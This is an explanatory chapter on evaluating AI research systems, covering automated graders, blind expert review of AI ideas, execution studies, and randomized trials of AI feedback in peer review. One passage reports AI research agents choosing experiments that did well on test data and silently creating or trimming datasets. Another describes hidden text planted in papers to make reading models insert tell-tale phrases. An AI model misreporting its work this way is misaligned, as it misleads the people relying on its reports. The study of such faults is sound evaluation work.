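Using several graders helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 judged each proof three times, and a proof was accepted if it passed at least twice. If each judgement wrongly passed 10% of bad proofs, 2.8% of bad proofs would be accepted if the errors were independent, but 10% would be if all three judgements were always wrong about the same proofs. Different models may share errors too. Song and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 often got the same questions wrong.

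Two graders can also reach similar totals while disagreeing on individual answers. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the same 1,116 answers and marked 504 and 505 correct, respectively. The totals would be just as close if each had passed 100 answers that the other had failed, so the evaluator should compare the grades answer by answer.

To check a grader against human judgment, the evaluator samples both passed and failed answers from every system and has qualified people mark them without seeing the grades. One of the *TCSAlgBench* researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs, a check that can catch bad proofs that passed but not good ones that failed.

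The sample gives two numbers: *a*, the share of good answers that the grader passes, and *b*, the share of bad answers that it passes. If the true share of good answers is *p*, the grader will report

r = ap + b(1 − p)

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of good answers (*a*) and 20% of bad ones (*b*). A system with 50% good answers will then score 57.5%, and one with 80% will score 80%, so the real difference of 30 points shrinks to 22.5. The evaluator can recover the true share of good answers, *p*, from the score, *r*, with p = (r − b)/(a − b), but only if *a* and *b* are right for that system. If the grader favors one system's style, the evaluator has to estimate them separately for each system.

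Evaluators can check the grading with less effort by altering good answers. They remove a necessary step from some, replace a citation in others with a plausible but irrelevant one, and pad the rest with empty sentences. The first two changes should lower the grade, and the padding shouldn't raise it.

Grading literature reviews this way is still difficult. *LitReview Arena* reports that even strong models only partly match experts' preferences on such work, so its researchers adjusted their grader to match the judgements of specialists in each topic. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) says the main open challenge is developing automated measures that agree with experts across fields. Graders can also exaggerate how much a tool helps, as GPT-4.1 did in the first Penda study.

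### Repeated runs, failures and costs

A system may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's expected success rate rose from 26% to 50% as it was allowed more attempts. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. *TCSAlgBench* therefore reports the share of proofs accepted in a single run, as evidence of reliability, and the share accepted in at least one of several runs, as evidence of capability. The leaderboard for *ScienceAgentBench*, which has 102 tasks from 44 published papers, shows minimum and maximum values with its scores.

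Cost can change which system is the better choice. In First Proof's third batch, GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for seven correct solutions, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for nine, so the two additional solutions cost about $926 each. That might be worth paying for a mathematician who has been stuck for a year, but not for someone with a thousand routine lemmas to check.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that, besides the failures, announcements of AI successes often leave out the costs, the amount of human help, how much of the solution was already in the literature, and how other models do on the same problems. A controlled benchmark supplies all of this except how much was already in the literature. Even a partial record is a large improvement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open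 mathematics problems it had given its model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. But it published the prompts for only ten, so mathematicians can't tell how much the wording of the other problems helped.

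## Expert review before and after the work is carried out

A new research idea can't be scored against an answer key because nobody knows yet whether it will work, so evaluators usually ask experts to predict whether it will. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, to write one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and 79 researchers scored all the ideas blind. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones. In a second study, other researchers carried out 43 of the ideas, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher. The first study is a good model for running an expert review, but even a well-run review can misjudge how ideas will turn out.

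### Choosing the reviewers

All 79 reviewers had published at least two papers, and 72 had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. They chose topics they knew, and nobody scored their own idea or one from their own institution. Reviewers who don't know a field tend to call old ideas new. The evaluator can detect this by including a few ideas published years ago and checking who recognizes them. Asking reviewers for evidence also helps. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't novel.

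Researchers who have just answered a question often know the most about it, but they may prefer their own approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. Adding a specialist who had no part in the original work would help detect bias. If the original researchers consistently give lower scores than the specialist, they may be defending their own method.

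### Hiding the source

Reviewers who know that a machine wrote something may mark it down or be too easily impressed. Hiding the author's name isn't enough, because the writing style can also reveal the source. Si and colleagues gave everyone the same template and had a language model rewrite all the ideas in one style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts correctly identified whether a rewritten idea came from AI or a human 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But the AI ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902, so the extra detail may explain some of their lead. An evaluator can set a word limit, or compare only proposals of similar length to see whether the lead shrinks.

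Reviewers may recognize AI work even when it is closely matched in format to human work. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 32 one-page proposals, eight by researchers and 24 by three models from mid-2025. All had the same four headings, and ChatGPT had corrected the researchers' grammar. Four reviewers still identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. They noticed round-number timelines and missing citations in the AI proposals, and slang such as "donuts" in the human ones. Their average scores for the two groups were almost the same, 3.51 out of 5 for AI and 3.52 for humans, but two newer language models scored the AI proposals about a point higher than the human ones.

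Asking reviewers to guess whether an AI or a human wrote a proposal shows whether the blinding worked. *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes this question in its review form. Reviewers should guess after scoring, since thinking about who wrote a proposal can influence their opinion of it. Liu's human reviewers guessed before scoring. If reviewers who guess "AI" score a proposal lower than those who guess "human", the blinding may have failed and affected the scores. But reviewers who dislike a proposal may also be more likely to guess that an AI wrote it.

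### Rubrics and independent scores

A single overall score may not show which qualities the reviewers cared about. In the first Si study, the overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). An evaluator who saw only the overall scores would have learned almost nothing about whether anyone could carry out the ideas. A rubric should therefore have a separate score for each quality and explain what the numbers mean.

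The order of the questions also matters, because a false criticism should get no credit for sounding important. The 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* first decided whether a criticism of a paper was correct. They judged its significance only if it was correct, and the evidence for it only if it had some significance.

First Proof's second test needed a clear boundary between "minor revisions", which counted as a pass, and "major revisions", which didn't. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees who found an error to call the revision minor if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction. When a rubric leaves such a boundary vague, reviewers give different grades to a fault they describe in the same words.

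Referees at that meeting could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. If three reviewers privately score a paper 3, 4 and 8, and the 8 came from a famous professor, all three may say 8 after a discussion. An evaluator who records only the final scores will see perfect agreement. Collecting scores before and after the discussion shows how much the reviewers changed their minds and whether they all moved towards the same person's score.

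### What agreement can tell you

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far reviewers agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers each pass 90% of items, chance agreement is 82%. If they agree 84% of the time, kappa is only 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. Careful reviewers can get a low kappa when nearly every item deserves a pass, because chance agreement is already high. The evaluator should therefore report kappa together with the raw agreement and the share of items that passed.

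Experts often agree only modestly about scholarly work. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, two people rated the relevance of 280 papers and agreed with a kappa of 0.31. Agreement between a person and a language model was lower, from −0.008 to 0.172. Both people gave 31 papers the top rating, and Claude gave that rating to only six of them.

Conference committees agree with each other about as well as those two people did. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, so they would have agreed about 62.5% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. *Towards End-to-End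 Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that a language-model reviewer matched conference decisions about as well as a second committee did (69% against 66%), but matching such inconsistent decisions is weak evidence of good judgement.

Reviewers seem to agree even less when they have no results to judge. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. It agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for NeurIPS papers in 2021 and 71.9% for papers at ICLR, another AI conference, in 2024.

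Experts can also agree and still be wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. Five specialists judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, no better than tossing a coin. The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps decide the majority.

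With only 45 pairs, the experts' true success rate could be from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues had also chosen pairs that were hard to predict. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% right, so past results may contain clues that the experts missed. Models without this training did no better than guessing.

### Planted errors and enough time

Reviewers may report no errors because there are none or because they didn't look hard enough. Planting errors in the work helps the evaluator tell which. Suppose reviewers find four real errors in a set of AI summaries and catch five of the ten that the evaluator planted. They seem to be missing half the errors, so the real total is probably closer to eight. The evaluator should plant errors in both human and AI work, warn reviewers that some items may contain them, and leave the altered items out of the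 quality comparison.

The planted errors should be about as hard to find as real ones. First Proof's referees often saw AI proofs that worked through routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes justifying a key claim only by appeal to "standard arguments". A reviewer who catches ten planted misprints could still miss a gap like that, so some of the planted errors should be in the difficult steps.

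Reviewers also need enough time to check the work. In the first Si study they spent an average of 32 minutes per idea, but individual reviews took anywhere from five minutes to two hours. Five minutes is enough to judge whether an idea sounds plausible, but not to search for earlier work. Signs of rushed reviewing include missed planted errors and scores that rise with length or polish. The evaluator can time a few trial reviews, pay for that much time, and record how long each reviewer takes. The total time grows quickly with the number of reviews. The 45 scientists who rated criticisms of papers spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or nearly ten minutes on each.

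### Forty-three ideas carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested the experts' predictions by having people do the research. Each participant chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it, written by either an expert or the Claude system. Participants didn't know which. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

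| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers judged "effectiveness" before the work by predicting how well the method would perform, and afterwards by assessing the results. The human ideas did about as well as reviewers had expected, but the AI ideas did much worse.

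The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the work, many assumed that the experiments would succeed and asked how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had been compared only with weak alternatives. Some problems were already in the plans. One AI idea called for a dataset that didn't exist, and several others proposed recruiting large numbers of people to judge the outputs, which had impressed the first reviewers but was too expensive. The participants replaced these human judges with automatic scoring in six projects based on AI ideas and none based on human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

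Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Reviewers found the human and AI projects about equally faithful to the original plans (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and rated their code the same.

The fall in novelty is odd, since running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Perhaps the second group of reviewers found earlier work that the first had missed, or disappointing results lowered their opinion of the rest of the project.

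### Why the tests gave different answers

The finished AI projects scored 0.66 points lower than the human ones for effectiveness. That difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two groups were really equal, is 0.27, and researchers usually want less than 0.05. But the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference has a p-value of 0.003.

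Si and colleagues explain that comparing each idea with itself removes the large differences in quality between ideas. This usually helps, but only if ideas that score well before the work also tend to score well afterwards. Here the correlations between early and late scores ran from −0.32 to 0.21, so subtracting one from the other probably removed little noise and may have added some. The result is clearer mainly because the difference being tested adds the AI ideas' lead before the work (1.17 points) to their deficit after it (0.66 points), which makes it almost three times as large as the deficit alone.

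The significant result therefore means that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. It doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse in the end.

Counting all 181 reviews separately gave a third result. By that count, the finished human projects were significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, each with a p-value of 0.01. But four or five people reviewed each project. If one participant's experiment fails, all of its reviewers will probably give low scores, and one failure is counted four or five times. The study compared ideas, so the analysis should treat each of the 43 ideas as one data point.

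The test by review was also one-sided, meaning it checked only whether the AI ideas were worse, while the test by idea was two-sided. A one-sided test halves the p-value when the results point in the expected direction. This difference explains only part of the disagreement, because halving the lowest p-values from the test by idea still gives about 0.09.

### How far to trust the result

All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and people could test them in a few months without much computing power. Ideas for longer projects in other fields might fare differently. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The human ideas were not the experts' best. Of the 49 experts, 37 had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the experts ranked their ideas at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

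Different people reviewed the ideas before and after the work was carried out. If the second group was stricter, that could explain why the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63. It would not explain why the AI ideas' score fell so much further, unless the reviewers were stricter only with the AI ideas, even though they couldn't see which ideas came from AI.

A bigger concern is that chance may have skewed which ideas reached the second study. Predicted effectiveness averaged 5.10 for all 49 human ideas and about 5.5 for all the AI ideas. For the ideas that people finished, it had averaged 4.83 for the human ideas and 6.00 for the AI ideas, so the AI ideas' lead was 1.17 points instead of about 0.4. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average when new people judge the same work. If both groups had moved all the way back to their original averages, that would account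 for 0.7 to 0.8 of the 1.83 points, leaving about one point for what the experiments revealed.

Dropouts add some uncertainty. Sixty-six people began and 23 didn't finish. One had been assigned an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. Some of them might have found more time for a more promising idea. If so, the worst ideas are missing from the results, and we can't tell how many of those came from the AI. People also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 on the human ideas. The AI projects may have been simpler, or people may have given up on them sooner.

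A good replication would have a second group of experts score the same untested ideas. Comparing the two groups' scores would show how much scores change just because the reviewers are different.

### Newer models

Tests with newer models differ too much from the Si study to show whether its result still holds. In Kirgis's shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out its own ideas, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each of two research questions. The researchers who graded the papers found its literature review impressive and its hypotheses similar to their own first approaches. But they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested good hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all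 the same faults.

This is the same pattern of promising plans and disappointing results, but it comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Experts in the study were also too pessimistic about the agents' ability to handle technical problems. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents fixed all but one and ran hundreds of experiments.

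In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated research with human research and finds a larger gap in the quality of ideas (2.23 standard deviations) than in execution (0.90). This fits the Si result better than the Kirgis result, where the first ideas were reasonable but the agents handled them badly.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested six of the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 small experiments, predicted the outcomes, and ranked the experiments in each set of five by how worthwhile they were. Other copies of the models then ran nearly all of them, including those ranked last. Language-model judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' favourites matched the judges' more often than random picks would have, but there was no clear evidence that they were better choices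 than whichever experiment the model had written down first. Kanke had no human ideas for comparison and no human judges, so this isn't a repetition of the Si study, but it suggests that current models are better at producing worthwhile experiments than at telling which of them are best.

Kanke's results also illustrate how rewarding successful predictions favours systems that make cautious ones. Four of the proposals tested the same claim, and the judges thought all four results supported it. Three correctly predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points, but the fourth failed because it had predicted at least 8.

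### Reviewing papers that an AI wrote

Some developers submit AI-written papers to conferences and treat acceptance as proof of quality. Kirgis and colleagues recount that one system, AI Scientist-v2, had three papers in blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. One success in three attempts is weak evidence of the quality of the next paper, given how often two committees disagree. Conference reviewers may also have only a few hours, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to check every line.

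A paper written by an AI system may not contain enough information to reveal its faults. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out research and write it up. Both tended to select experiments that had done well on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is, and both sometimes created or trimmed datasets without reporting it in the paper. A language model checking for these faults was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the code and the record of the work. Human reviewers might do better or worse, but they can't notice a discarded experiment that the paper never mentions. An evaluator should therefore give them the code, the full record and enough time to read both.

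### Taking the work one step further

Experts can misjudge unfinished work because they have to imagine the rest, which is harder when the text is polished. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind study of 26 pairs. Each pair contained an idea that its authors had carried out and a rewritten version that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the pairs.

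Few evaluators can afford the full remedy. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which comes to about $2,660 per idea for 103 hours, while a review of an untested idea cost $25. But a much smaller step can often expose a problem:

| Output | A cheap next step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Research idea | Run a small version against a simple alternative | The effect is tiny, or the data don't exist |
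| Analysis code | Run it on data with a known answer | The code works but the method is wrong |
| Citation | Find the passage that should support the claim | The source says something else |
| Proof | Write out the hardest step in full | The "standard argument" doesn't apply |
| Philosophical objection | Ask a defender of the original view to reply | The objection misreads the view, or has a known answer |
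| Literature review | Have a student write a page using only the review | The sources don't fit together, or a key work is missing |

The defender's reply to the philosophical objection shouldn't settle whether the objection succeeds, since people rarely concede a point about their own view. A third philosopher could read the exchange, without knowing who or what raised the objection, and judge whether the reply answers it.

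A good idea can fail because it was carried out badly. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models carried out ideas automatically. On one task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote it. Having two people or systems try the same idea independently helps show whether a failure came from the idea or from how it was carried out.

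Short trials can also make a system look better than it is. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites tests in which AI agents from 2024 and 2025 outperformed human experts when time was short but did worse when it was plentiful. If the real task takes weeks, at least a few of the trials should run for more than an afternoon.

The evaluator should also test some of the outputs that the experts scored low, as when checking an automatic grader. With 60 ideas and enough money to test 12, the evaluator could draw four at random from each of the top, middle and bottom thirds. If the bottom four do as well as the top four, the experts' scores may not be a good way to choose ideas.

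## Field trials with researchers doing their own work

Carrying out an AI system's ideas shows how good the ideas are, but only a field trial can show whether researchers do better work with the system. The organisers have to make several choices before the trial starts.

### From random assignment to records of use

The organisers first decide whether to randomly assign people, teams, departments or pieces of work. If half the doctoral students in a laboratory get the library's assistant, the other half may soon be using it too, because people who share an office also share tips and sometimes passwords. This shrinks the difference between the groups. Assigning whole laboratories prevents most of this, but 80 students in ten laboratories then provide much less evidence than 80 students assigned individually.

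It is getting harder to define what an AI system should be compared with. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how access to AI changes what people achieve. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so any measured benefit is relative to an older tool. If the library made its comparison group give up the chatbots that students already use, the assistant would probably look more useful than it is.

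Skill with language models varies so much that a trial should give participants the training that ordinary users will get. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from a model, but perhaps much more after six months of learning to use it. The organisers can also measure experience beforehand and randomize novices and experienced users separately, so that neither arm of the trial gets most of the skilled people.

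The organisers should choose the main outcome in advance, and the people who judge quality shouldn't know which group produced the work. Participants nearly always know whether they have AI, and their expectations may change how hard they work.

A trial has to last long enough for the outcome to occur, which for the library means until students finish their literature reviews. But a longer trial gives students more time to share access and the vendor more time to change the product.

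The organisers need to know who in each group actually used AI. They can log requests to the assistant if participants consent, but the logs won't show what people in the comparison group do on their own phones. Paskov's interviewees suggested lending participants laptops that block AI sites, or letting them admit after the trial, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

### Parallel, crossover and staggered trials

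In a *parallel* trial, each participant stays in one group throughout. This is the simplest design, and what participants learn from the system can affect the comparison group only if people in the two groups talk to each other. However, researchers differ widely in speed and ability, so detecting a modest effect requires many participants.

In a *crossover* trial, each participant works both with and without the system, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the differences in ability, so the trial needs fewer participants. But the effects of the first period can carry over into the second. A student who finds 20 key papers with the assistant in the autumn still knows them when working without it in the spring. This improves the spring results, so the trial underestimates the assistant's benefit. Crossover trials suit short, separate tasks, such as checking manuscripts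 for errors, but not a thesis literature review, which each student writes only once.

In a *staggered* trial, everyone eventually gets the system, in random order. Suppose some departments get the assistant in January and the others in April. By the end of March, students' coverage of the key papers has risen from 50% to 62% in the January departments and from 50% to 58% in the April departments. The assistant's effect is the difference between the two gains, which is four points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the January departments alone would have given 12 points.

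People may be more willing to join a staggered trial, since nobody has to go without AI for long. Some developers refused to join METR's second trial because they would have had to do half their work without it. One of Paskov's interviewees said that companies often release products in phases anyway, so randomizing the order would be little extra trouble. But the order has to be random, or at least unrelated to how people would perform. If the most enthusiastic departments get access first, the trial partly measures their enthusiasm. And once every department has access, no comparison group remains for measuring long-term effects.

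### Models that change during a trial

A language model may change during a field trial, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. Paskov and colleagues sorted the experts' concerns into nine difficulties and judged this one the most specific to language models. One expert had noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, although its name hadn't changed. The earlier version was no longer available, so a three-month study might have compared two different systems without anyone knowing.

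If every participant with access to the assistant gets the update on the same day, the two groups are still comparable, but the measured effect may not match that of either version. For example, if the assistant raises coverage by 4 points for the first five weeks and by 12 points after an update, the average over a ten-week trial will be 8 points. If only some participants get the update, people in the same group are using different systems, and evaluators can mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people.

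The best protection against version changes is an agreement with the vendor to keep one version available until the trial ends. Without that agreement, the organisers can record which version produced each answer and report results before and after each change. The library might reasonably let the product change, because the service it is buying will keep changing. It would then be testing the subscription, and it shouldn't attribute the result to any one model.

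The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Fourteen of the 16 experts worked at American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews may not cover difficulties that arise mainly inside companies.

### Unrequested feedback for authors

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, tested whether AI feedback leads authors to revise their papers. They used manuscripts posted in the first half of 2024 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before publication. Within each of 150 fields, they randomly assigned manuscripts to two groups. Authors in one group got an email with a private link to comments on their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check, all generated by a language model. Authors in the other group got no email.

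The researchers began with 34,340 manuscripts but excluded 3,320 whose authors had posted a new version before the emails went out, which left 31,020. Excluding cases after randomization can ruin a trial because the treatment may influence which cases drop out, but it was safe here because nobody had received an email yet.

Over the next month, the feedback group posted 0.005 more revisions per manuscript than the other group, a relative increase of 12.55%. The absolute and relative figures give very different impressions of the same result. Together they imply about 4.0 revisions per 100 manuscripts without feedback and 4.5 with it, or one extra revision for every 200 manuscripts. Across the 15,542 manuscripts in the feedback group, that comes to roughly 80 extra revisions.

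This is the effect of sending the email. Some authors may never have opened it, so the effect on those who read the feedback is probably larger. Some of the effect could also come from the email serving as a reminder, since any message about a paper might prompt its author to upload a corrected version. Wang and colleagues decided against sending the other group an email without feedback because authors might have dismissed it as spam. They could have isolated the effect of the comments by sending that group only the grammar check. An exploratory comparison of the texts suggested slightly more substantive changes in the feedback group, but the trial didn't measure whether the papers got better.

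The feedback also slightly increased the use of AI in later writing. The researchers ran an AI detector on abstracts posted over the next year by authors whose earlier papers showed little sign of AI. The estimated share of AI-generated text averaged 0.150 for authors who had been sent feedback and 0.142 for the others, a relative difference of 5.29%. Detectors make mistakes, but random assignment should spread those mistakes evenly across the groups. Because the researchers tested only abstracts, the result can't show whether authors also began using AI to search the literature or check their arguments.

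The effect on revisions was concentrated among authors who may have less access to feedback. Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers with no contacted author in a country where English is an official language, and hardly at all for other papers. They also rose by 18.9% for authors early in their careers, while the effect for more senior authors was not statistically significant. But finding a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the effects differ, which would require testing the difference directly.

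### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR

At the ICLR 2025 conference, the feedback went to reviewers instead. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that read each selected review an hour after it was submitted. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, and privately suggested improvements, which reviewers could ignore. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were assigned to get feedback. The middle group can show whether feedback to one reviewer affects the other reviews of the same paper.

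Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly favours the system because it leaves out 3,521 of the 22,467 reviews the researchers selected for feedback. Those 3,521 got no feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. The control group also included reviews that needed no improvement, so a fair comparison has to include them in both groups. Even if none of the reviewers who got no feedback made changes, 22.4% of the whole selected group did, 13 points more than in the control group.

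*Intention-to-treat* analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. By this measure, being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average, while reviewers who updated after getting feedback added 80 words. The 80-word figure comes from a self-selected group, since reviewers who submitted early were more likely to make changes and may have been more conscientious anyway. Reviews in the control group grew by seven words on average. If all of that growth came from the 9.4% who updated, they added about 74 words each without AI feedback. The feedback therefore seems to have led more people to edit their reviews without making each edit much longer.

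Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those 100 from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions. They also left out reviews that people in the control group had revised without AI feedback, which may have improved too. So the 89% doesn't measure the share of reviews that AI feedback would improve.

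Effects on the rest of the process were small. Authors wrote 6% longer replies when their reviewer had been selected for feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Two policies at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received more than 24,000 papers in 2026 and tested two policies on reviewers' use of language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

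Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy, the researchers moved a random 10% to the conservative one. Separately, they randomly assigned a policy to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. They then compared reviews of the same paper written under different policies, using the 940 papers that had at least one review of each kind.

| Outcome | Papers randomized | Reviewers randomized |
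|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted, conservative and permissive | 27.0% and 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Average score from 1 to 6, permissive minus conservative | 0.01 higher | 0.002 higher |
| Review length under the permissive policy | About 7% longer | About 5.5% longer |
| Quality rating from −2.5 to 2.5, permissive minus conservative | 0.08 higher | 0.007 lower |

Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, gave the quality ratings. Some of the 0.08 may reflect length. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews padded without adding useful information. When they adjusted for length, the 0.08 fell to 0.04.

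This trial tested policies, not the quality of AI reviewing. Even the permissive policy forbade reviewers to ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, so the near-zero effects are not evidence that AI can review papers. The results do suggest that allowing limited help did little to change which papers were accepted at one conference in 2026.

### When people break the rules

Many reviewers ignored their policy, and estimates of how many depend heavily on the method:

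| How use was measured | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases (share of reviews) | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Anonymous survey (share of reviewers reporting any use) | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Text classifier (share of randomized reviewers' reviews marked AI-generated or mixed) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

To catch reviewers who used a language model, the conference put invisible text in the papers instructing any model that read them to include two particular phrases in its output. This method almost never flags an innocent reviewer, but it catches only people who upload the paper and then copy the phrases into their review. The survey relies on reviewers to remember what they did and report it honestly. The classifier, a commercial program called Pangram, makes mistakes and can't detect a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper. Reviewers broke the permissive policy too, and 36.5%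 of the survey respondents under it reported at least one forbidden use.

Rule-breaking makes the two groups more alike, so the difference between them understates the effect of use. Suppose AI improves every user's reviews by ten points, and 20% of reviewers use it under a ban, compared with 90% when it is allowed. The policy changes the behaviour of only 70 reviewers in every 100, so the groups will differ by seven points. Dividing by that change in use recovers the effect per user:

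effect per user = effect of the policy / difference in the share of people who use AI

With the paper-level quality rating and the survey figures, this gives 0.08 / (0.915 − 0.225), or about 0.12. The answer applies only to reviewers who use AI when it is allowed and stop when it is banned. It also rests on four assumptions:

- Chance alone determined which papers got which policy.
- The policy affected quality only by changing whether reviewers used AI.
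- The ban didn't drive anybody to use AI who would otherwise have avoided it.
- The survey figures describe the reviewers whose work produced the 0.08.

The last assumption clearly fails. The survey's 1,486 respondents came from a wider group, including reviewers who had chosen their policy and some from a separate track where AI was banned for everyone. The survey excluded people the conference had caught breaking the rules. Papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who weren't allowed to use AI. The conference's totals imply that only about 59% of the reviews of those papers came from reviewers who were allowed to use it. That would reduce the gap in use from 69 points to about 41 and raise the effect per user to about 0.20. Using the classifier's figures for the randomized papers, which give a gap of about 22 points, would raise the effect to 0.37.

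The second assumption is doubtful too. Moving a paper to the conservative policy also changed who could review it, because reviewers assigned to the permissive policy were no longer eligible. Some of the 0.08 may therefore come from different reviewers rather than different use of AI. Randomizing reviewers avoids this problem, and that comparison found a difference of −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.112 to 0.097). The interval includes 0.08, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the comparison that better protects against this bias provides no evidence of an improvement, and correcting for rule-breaking can't turn its near-zero estimate into a clear benefit.

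Comparing reviewers who used AI with those who didn't, regardless of the policy they were assigned, would lose the benefit of randomization, because people who choose to use AI may be busier, younger or less confident in English than people who don't.

### Teams checking published studies

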